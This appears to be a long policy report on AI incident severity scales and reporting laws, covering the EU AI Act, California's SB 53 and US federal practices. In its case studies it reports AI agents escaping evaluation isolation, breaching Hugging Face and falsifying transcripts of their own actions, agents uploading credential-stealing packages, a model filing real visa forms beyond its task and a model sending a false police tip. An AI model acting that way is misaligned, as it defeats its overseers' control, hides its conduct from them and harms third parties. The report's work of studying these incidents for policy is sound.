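*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added the severity levels and a tool that automatically grades incidents in the same ten categories. The grades appear on a public website, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which, according to its page *How is AI harming us?*, covers about 1,600 incidents. The scale now has 13 categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. The three new categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know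 and believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

CSET mentioned psychological harm as a possible category in 2023, but it was added late because CSET's suggested list included only the intangible harms that annotators had found in their incidents.

### Two calls to a language model

In 2025, Mylius described a tool that ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. In the first run, the model read the reports, summarised the incident, listed the harms by category and classified the type of risk and its cause. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured facts from the first.

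Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had led the model to misclassify incidents. An angry opinion column and a neutral news story about the same data leak should produce the same list of facts, and therefore the same grade. Separating the steps is a sensible way to keep salience, the public attention an incident draws, out of the score.

However, the second call cannot recover anything the first one missed. If the summary includes a patient's hospital visit but omits their later death, the model will grade the incident as an injury. The tool stores a short reason for every decision, so a person can trace such a mistake. It also rates how well the reports support a reliable classification. In Mylius's spot checks, roughly a fifth of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's.

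An incident also gets more than one grade per category. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses data from June 2026, in which each of the original ten categories has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Each incident therefore has 30 ratings, and a triage officer would need to know which of them a headline grade came from.

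### What the levels mean

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adapted CSET's categories and Mylius's levels for a survey of 272 AI experts. These are their anchors for three of the ten categories:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None, or under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
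| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | A breach affecting over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

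The physical anchors are very coarse. An accident that leaves someone paralysed but kills nobody is "minor". "Casualties" usually includes the injured, but the scale puts severe injuries without a death in level 2, so at level 3 the word seems to mean deaths. If so, level 4 runs from 100 deaths to a million. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which Hoffmann and Frase cite as a case involving an algorithmic system, killed 346 people and would get the same grade as a disaster that killed 900,000.

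The privacy anchors depend mostly on how many people are affected and little on what leaked. A leak of 900 patients' HIV results is "minor", while a leak of 2,000 names and email addresses is "substantial". A health regulator using these anchors for triage would probably rank the two in the wrong order.

The survey's version has no column for psychological harm. A suicide can count as a death, but months of severe distress must be graded under another heading or left ungraded. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* when they applied the escalation criteria described at the start to ten AI incidents. Neither large numbers of sexualised deepfakes nor signs of mental illness among ChatGPT users reached level 4 in any category, although regulators had treated such harms as severe. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity did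 not fit the descriptions of the levels.

Gomez and colleagues also point out that existing scales don't account for who was harmed. A chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis, and a sexualised deepfake of a child is legally different from one of an adult. The tracker's new category for child sexual exploitation covers the deepfake example but not the psychosis one.

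### The same number in different columns

Mylius intends the levels to rank incidents within a category and, in the tool's documentation, does not claim that the harms in each row of the table are equally bad. A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but not necessarily worse than a 3 for physical harm.

Saeri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own version. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which is grouped with "over 1 million deaths" at level 5, might belong with 100 million deaths. The money column raises the same difficulty, since it places a $1 million loss at the same level as one death.

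The MIT AI Incident Tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category. This helps users find cases to read, but it gives a leak of data on two million people the same rank as an accident that killed 200. An official with only one team available could not use that ranking to decide which incident the team should handle.

The same level name can also mean different things in different fields. "Catastrophic" means one death on the five-level scale in ISO's guidance for medical devices, multiple deaths in ICAO's aviation matrix, and more than a million deaths in the expert survey. The death tolls in a hospital's report of a "catastrophic" AI failure and a researcher's forecast of one may therefore differ by a factor of a million.

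### Scales built for larger risks

The survey's top level starts so high because the experts were estimating the harm from whole types of risk over five years, not grading incidents. For each type they knew about, from fraud to AI-assisted weapons, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how much harm they expected. They did this once assuming current practices would continue and once assuming cost-effective safeguards, and revised their answers over three rounds after seeing what other experts had written.

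A five-year forecast adds up many incidents, so it can need higher anchors than a scale for single incidents. In an early draft, catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion. Pilot testers found that too low because some AI risks already appeared to cost more than that every year, even though no single incident came close. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They knew about the gap but didn't add a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder to answer.

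For the same reason, a triage desk shouldn't use the experts' ratings to grade individual incidents. Fraud can be a severe risk to a country even when nearly every scam is a small incident.

The results also show that risks with the same mean severity score can differ in their chance of catastrophic harm. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states, and dangerous AI capabilities both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if practices did not change, compared with 16.6% for competitive dynamics. In a hypothetical case, one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, and another has equal chances of causing level 1 and level 5 harm. Both average 3, but the first kills at most 99 people, while the second kills more than 500,000 on average.

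The chance of reaching level 5 is more informative than the mean, though it depends heavily on how that level is defined. Experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under current practices. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Part of the difference comes from who was asked, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The definition must also contribute, particularly since a $100 billion loss with no deaths also counts as catastrophic in the survey.

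*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI. Engineers using this method trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident, then estimate how likely and how harmful each would be. Because there is so little history to draw on for AI, the paper recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. Assessors also have to record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

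Tenfold bands would suit early triage quite well. An official who cannot tell whether a failure might kill 200 people or 800 could still choose the band from 100 to 1,000. They would also split the expert survey's level 4 into four bands, separating the Boeing crashes from a disaster thousands of times larger. They would not make the first estimate more accurate, and on the first day of an AI incident that estimate can easily be uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

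The OECD's official definitions, which Perset and Aranda set out, are coarser than any of these scales. They have three tiers for harm that has happened: an AI incident, a serious AI incident, and an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources. Unlike the numerical scales, the top tier usefully measures harm relative to the victims' capacity to respond, so a failure that a large city could absorb might be a disaster for a small island.

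### When nearly everything is minor

Whatever the anchors, graders put most AI incidents near the bottom. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, looked at 75 self-driving vehicle incidents recorded between 2014 and early 2025. To see whether severity was changing, they gave each level a weight and added up the scores:

| Level | Incidents | Weight | Share of total score |
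|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 33 | 1 | 18% |
| Minor | 39 | 3 | 65% |
| Substantial | 3 | 10 | 17% |
| Severe | 0 | 50 | 0% |

96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor. The three rated "substantial" were a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software, and a Cruise robot taxi that dragged a pedestrian.

Two well-known fatal crashes, involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, are not among the three because Abraham and colleagues used the tracker's ratings of national security impact as a stand-in for severity. A complaint about marketing might reasonably outrank a single death in its effect on national security, but that order is indefensible as a measure of harm to people. Abraham and colleagues list the missing deaths as a limitation.

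These lopsided grades would be little help to a triage team with time to investigate ten of the incidents. The team would take the three substantial ones, then have to choose seven of the 39 minor ones without guidance from the grades. It would need a scale with finer levels near the bottom, or a second measure such as how much harm a quick response could still prevent.

Weighting also makes trends fragile. The monthly number of incidents was flat, while the weighted score rose slightly. A rise that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time, which is weak evidence, though the researchers suggest it is worth watching. The rise also depends on a handful of grades. The total score for the 75 incidents is 180. If that total counts both fatal crashes as minor, regrading them as severe would raise it to 274, and those two incidents would account for more than a third of it.

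The wider database follows the same pattern. Giudici and colleagues report that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data were at level 1 for direct financial harm and only ten were at level 5. With so few incidents at level 5, a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. If the model wrongly moved one in a hundred of the level 1 incidents to level 5, it would add about 12 false catastrophes to the ten incidents already there.

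Many of those level 1 grades mean that no loss was reported, not that the loss was small, because the tracker uses "negligible" for both. A racist chatbot reply that cost nobody any money can therefore count as a negligible financial incident. Separate codes for "none reported" and "small" would show how many level 1 grades reflect real but minor harm. They would also give a triage officer a reason to follow up when no harm was reported, since early reports often leave out losses and injuries that nobody has discovered yet.

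Without that distinction, even a careful statistical analysis can produce an odd result. Giudici and colleagues use only the order of the levels, and measure how unevenly incidents are spread across them with a version of the Gini index used for income inequality. Environmental harm scores highest, at 0.461, because almost every grade in that category is "negligible". A category would score 0.462 if all its incidents had the same grade, and MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* notes that only one incident had ever scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

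The researchers caution that a high value does not mean greater severity, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look when officials set priorities. Officials who followed that order would start with environmental damage, where the database records almost no harm, and end with malicious content, even though its direct harms are the most concentrated towards the upper levels.

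## Which AI incidents must be reported by law, and how fast?

Unlike a severity label in a database, a reporting law obliges companies to act, so legislators have to decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to report. They have mostly used yes-or-no criteria, or gates, usually with a deadline for reporting.

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product set up for some use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a model is the trained component inside it. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Both articles use the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes in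 full. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. Those deadlines are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

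| Law | What the company must report | Harm needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Actual | 2 days |
| | A death | Actual | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | Actual | 15 days |
| | A breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Neither injury nor loss, only the breach | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
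| AI Act, Article 55 | Any serious incident, as defined for Article 73 | As above | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Actual | 2 days |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach | Neither injury nor loss, only the breach | 5 days |
| | A death | Actual | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | As under Article 73 | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights | Actual death or bodily injury | 15 days |
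| | Loss of control of a model | Actual death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| | Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised | Actual | 15 days |
| | A model's deception of its developer | Potential | 15 days |
| | Any of these four, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As above, plus potential | 24 hours |

In the EU rows, the harm must have happened, but a reasonable likelihood that AI caused it is enough. The Act's deadlines closely follow those for medical devices, but the device rules also cover an incident that "might have led" to serious harm, and Article 3(49) of the Act has no such wording. Read literally, its definition does not cover a case where a technician stops a faulty AI system just before it blacks out a city.

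SB 53 took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A provider should check the current start date before relying on these deadlines, and should also check whether a final version has replaced the draft guidelines on Article 73 that the Commission published in September 2025.

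New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says California's SB 53 inspired both. New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. The version agreed with legislators when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, with the duty due to start in January 2027.

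### One injury or fifty

SB 53 contains a very high threshold and a very low one, and they are easy to confuse. The high threshold is in the definition of a catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (Setting those two figures side by side also implies a sum of money per person.) The model must also do one of the following:

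- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The triggers for stolen weights and loss of control do not use that definition. One death or one bodily injury is enough, and the injury need not be serious. The law does not define "loss of control".

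Together, the two thresholds can require a developer to report a minor incident but not a much more serious one. If a model escapes its developer's control and causes a road accident in which one person sprains a wrist, the developer must report it. If the escaped model instead destroys $900 million of other companies' data and hurts nobody, the developer need not report it unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. LawAI reads the catastrophic-risk trigger as covering only harm above the 50-person or $1 billion mark. On that reading, if a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people, the attack falls below the threshold. A developer could read the trigger more broadly, since an attack that killed 40 might easily have killed 60, but the wording leaves room not to report it.

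That order is wrong by the law's own purpose. In its findings, the legislature wrote that reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Authorities learn far more about emerging risks from a chemical attack than from a sprained wrist.

California's SB 53 requires companies to report a death only if it happens in one of the ways the law lists. It probably doesn't cover a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, because nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of it. The EU Code could require a report of the same death within ten days if the company thought it reasonably likely that its model had contributed.

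Deception is the only one of California's four reporting triggers that doesn't require harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company can check its logs for the deception, but it has to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

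The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because it applies only to a "critical safety incident", one that already meets one of the four triggers. If a developer loses control of a model that is about to kill someone but has not yet hurt anyone, the loss-of-control trigger has not been met. Unless the deception trigger applies, neither deadline starts until the first injury, when a warning is less useful.

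The report can be very short. It must include a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend it later but don't have to. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report.

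### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an AI incident tested the laws of California and the EU at the same time. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

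According to LawAI, there were about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks by themselves), and 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of them falsified the transcripts of their own actions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

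California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI did notify the EU authorities (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*).

Two of California's triggers require "death or bodily injury", which rules them out because the breach is not known to have hurt anyone. The $1 billion figure very likely rules out a third. The deception trigger comes closest to applying. Agents that falsify their transcripts are arguably deceiving their developer, and the exception for evaluations might not apply because OpenAI had designed this one to test hacking, not deception. But the episode must also have shown a materially increased catastrophic risk. Careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether it did, and LawAI argues that no developer can make this judgement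 with confidence.

Another reason SB 53 might not have applied is that its triggers cover only frontier models. LawAI points out that public data does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible was above the computing threshold.

The EU's definition, read literally, does not clearly cover the breach either. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a sufficiently serious violation of fundamental rights. "Serious harm to property" is a closer fit, but according to LawAI, "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

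The difference came from the phrase "serious cybersecurity breach", which is not in the Act. It appears in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, and the Commission's guidelines for model providers use nearly the same phrase. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights as an example. LawAI infers from "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither the Code nor the guidelines are binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

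The EU duty also depended on which models took part. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act. If only the internal model had escaped, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting it, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same breach.

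OpenAI's notification is therefore weak evidence that the European duty works. In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

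In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request to the breach. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reported that OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

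OpenAI's proposal goes well beyond the present law because the word "could" would remove the need for confirmed harm. But the conduct must threaten both security controls and confidential information, so a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files would arguably not qualify.

California has started to revise the law. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The recommendations, published in November, include expanded incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, so the triggers in the table above still apply.

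### What Washington added in October

The federal government took up incident reporting after a different case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

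Anthropic disclosed this in October. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, it put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

A task force's demand is not a statute that defines which incidents must be reported. According to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies were still deciding at the end of November what to report, when and how after their models broke out.

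The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents, from technical controls to notifying the government. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that breach its operator's stated or implied limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it.

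This trigger does not require harm. According to Hoefer, an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

Another case from October, in which an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia, shows how much the choice of reporting trigger matters. The table applies four definitions to the three cases. Only the first entry under SB 53 is an official finding, and the rest are illustrative.

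| Case | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's proposed trigger | Federal control incident (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | No | Probably |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | No | Probably |

The voluntary definition is the only one likely to cover all three, but it is also the vaguest, because each company has to decide which actions are "significant" and what limits its instructions implied. A stray visa form might seem trivial to one company and alarming to another.

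California's law could make federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal standard instead, and would break California law by violating it. It is doubtful that the October practices could qualify, because a document that only recommends notifying the government may not be strict enough.

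### The dispute over narrow triggers

Legislators wrote SB 53 narrowly partly because deaths and injuries are clear triggers for reporting. A company's staff can usually tell whether someone has died or been injured, and its lawyers would find that hard to dispute. With a vaguer trigger, such as "concerning behaviour", people could argue over every case. The legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier.

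Broad triggers can also overwhelm officials with reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a week, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent does something outside its instructions. If the developer had to report every case, it would file 100 reports a week, or 5,200 a year. At two hours per report, one developer would occupy about six full-time officials. Most of the reports would be about minor errors, such as a file saved in the wrong folder. The FDA's millions of device reports, many of them late or mislabelled, suggest the worry is realistic.

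Governments also have a reason to wait. Singer and colleagues warn that responding too early risks locking in ineffective policies, although delay could leave people exposed to serious risks. A legislature that wrote detailed reporting triggers in 2025 might have chosen the wrong ones, since few people then were thinking about breaches like those of 2026.

LawAI replies that SB 53's triggers are narrow but unclear. The deception trigger depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk, and the law requires a report when a foreign state steals a model's weights only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. An observable event, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment, would be a clearer trigger than a forecast of catastrophe and would catch incidents sooner. This seems right for most of the events LawAI has in mind. For example, a company that has checked knows whether its agents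 broke into another company's computers.

According to GovAI, people learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI argues that if reporting laws had been working well, officials would have expected to hear of at least some of these incidents through mandatory reports. It recommends extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

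Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks to guide later policy. Reporting triggers that require a death will produce very little of that evidence. European aviation authorities investigate last-second near-collisions because they can learn the same lesson as from a crash, without the harm. Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step and write that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

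None of this fully resolves the worry about the volume of reports. Adding the federal agencies' word "significant" would screen out the misplaced files but bring back some of the uncertainty that the narrow triggers were meant to avoid. Regulators can accept some uncertainty if a wrong guess does little harm. A company that files an unnecessary report loses a few hours, but if it wrongly stays silent, other developers may suffer the same breach. SB 53 makes the mistake of wrongly staying silent harder to repair because, as LawAI points out, it does not authorise the state to share incident reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

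A candid report can also be used against the company that files it. Hoefer notes that a useful report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a prosecutor or an injured person's lawyer would want. Under the EU Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. GovAI proposes going further and testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and honestly. Aviation has such protections. For AI, officials would have to limit them carefully, or a company could escape punishment for recklessness by reporting promptly.

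Some argue that the laws cover too few companies as well as too few incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Anyone can run such models without a frontier developer's permission. SB 53 encourages reports about less powerful models but does not require them. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but officials do not have to review these reports.

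A company must also notice an incident before it can report it. The Anthropic model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so even if the law had covered the false tip, a report in early October could have been on time. Under such a rule, a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time and may never have to report. LawAI therefore wants any broader definition to come with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

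## Which AI incidents do event-by-event criteria miss?

Reporting laws assume that a company can discover an incident on a particular day and say what harm it did, but some harms from AI have no such day. For example, thousands of people may each use a chatbot to make a few abusive images, or a chatbot may worsen the mental health of a small share of its users every week for years. Gomez and colleagues applied their escalation criteria, introduced at the start, to ten AI incidents to see which kinds the criteria would miss.

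### Eight criteria and three outcomes

A grader works through the criteria in order and stops when one of them settles the outcome:

| | Question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | A confident "no" means discard |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | "No" means discard |
| 3 | Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen model weights or loss of control? | "Yes" means escalate |
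| 4 | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | "Yes" means grade them together |
| 5 | Has harm in any one category reached Level 4 or 5? | "Yes" means escalate |
| 6 | Does harm that crosses borders need an international response? | Escalate or alert, depending on the details |
| 7 | Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries? | "Yes" means escalate |
| 8 | Was it a near miss that could have reached Level 4 and could recur in other systems? | "Yes" means alert, "no" means discard |

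To escalate is to mobilise an international response. An alert offers countries information or support, and a discarded incident may still need national action.

An incident can qualify for escalation through either severity or spread. Level 4 harm in a single country is enough under criterion 5, although *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* elsewhere calls a severe incident a domestic matter if one country can handle it. Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two countries is enough at any level.

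Criterion 7 depends on the fraction of the damage that is permanent, from 0 to 1. Graders start with the highest fraction consistent with the first reports and lower it if better evidence supports it. For instance, if someone poisons a model's training data, engineers might block the source within hours but need months to retrain the model, if they can afford to.

### The ten incidents

| Incident | Result | Deciding criterion |
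|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | 5 |
| Users of the Grok chatbot made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | 6 |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database of access tokens exposed | Alert | 8 |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate | 6 |
| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | 8 |
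| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI | Discard | 1 |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | 1 |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated fake news | Escalate | 5 |
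| A linked network filled the web with propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | 5 |

The criteria worked best on events with a clear start and an identifiable role for AI. Two of the discards are harder to defend. The researchers estimated the military case at Level 5, the highest in the set, and discarded it as out of scope, although criterion 2 as written excludes no field. They suggest a "refer out" route for such cases. They also discarded the ricin plot, although criterion 1 is supposed to keep a case open while AI's role is uncertain, as it seems to have been here. If AI help had been confirmed, the plot would have escalated at once under criterion 3.

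### Three million images at Level 3

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Elon Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. At least 1.8 million of the later images were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a broader definition and estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The Center based the estimate for children on 101 images found in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

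Gomez and colleagues give a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) attributes that number to the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted images that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying" over 24 hours, so it is a one-day average and probably not the peak. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the non-profit's estimate at 190 a minute, or 11,400 an hour, averaged over all 11 days. The two counts used different definitions, neither of which depends on whether the person in the picture had consented.

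A single image might score Level 2 or 3. Graded together, the images reached Level 3 in several categories, including privacy and rights, but still did not reach Level 4 in any. The incident escalated under criterion 6 because regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations, which documented harm across borders.

A national regulator that adopted only the severity test would therefore have left three million images below its threshold. Regulators in Britain and the EU took the case more seriously. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

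Counting incidents would not have helped either, because OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records all three million images as one entry. A count would give that entry the same weight as one about a single faulty parking camera.

### What OpenAI measured

The psychological harm case rests largely on an estimate from OpenAI. Gomez and colleagues describe it as about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines the 0.07% more narrowly and reports suicidal signs separately:

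| Possible sign | Share of weekly users |
|---|---|
| A mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

OpenAI's report gives no headcount, but City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the 0.07% at roughly 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million users. On that basis, 1.2 million people a week showed suicidal signs. Some people appear in more than one row, so the total for psychosis, mania and suicidal signs is between 1.2 million and about 1.8 million, at least twice the figure in the stress test.

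These are also counts of people who show signs of illness, and many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. Some are not ill, because OpenAI accepts false positives to catch more real cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 users in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500 would flag 0.07% of users, and 43% of those flagged would be false positives. The estimate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT injured.

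### Four ways to miss an incident

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four features of existing rules. One is requiring confirmed harm, as California's law mostly does. A developer may see a thief copy its model's weights but will rarely see what the thief does with them, while people outside the company may see the damage without knowing where it came from. The researchers would escalate without confirmed harm when there is little time to act, severe and permanent harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result.

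They illustrate this with the school shooting. OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Yet their own framework excludes the case at criterion 1, on the grounds that AI did not help cause the shooting. A rule that catches such warnings would have to cover threats that an AI company happens to see, as well as harms that its system causes.

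Rules that grade each incident singly miss harms like the Grok images, which are individually minor and collectively enormous.

Other rules use legal tests that nobody can apply quickly. To apply the EU's fundamental-rights test, a triage officer would have to identify the relevant laws, decide what counts as a breach of each, and work out how a breach would appear in a company's data. The researchers want officials to agree on measurable substitutes in advance. For Grok, one substitute might have been the number of sexualised images of identifiable people posted each day.

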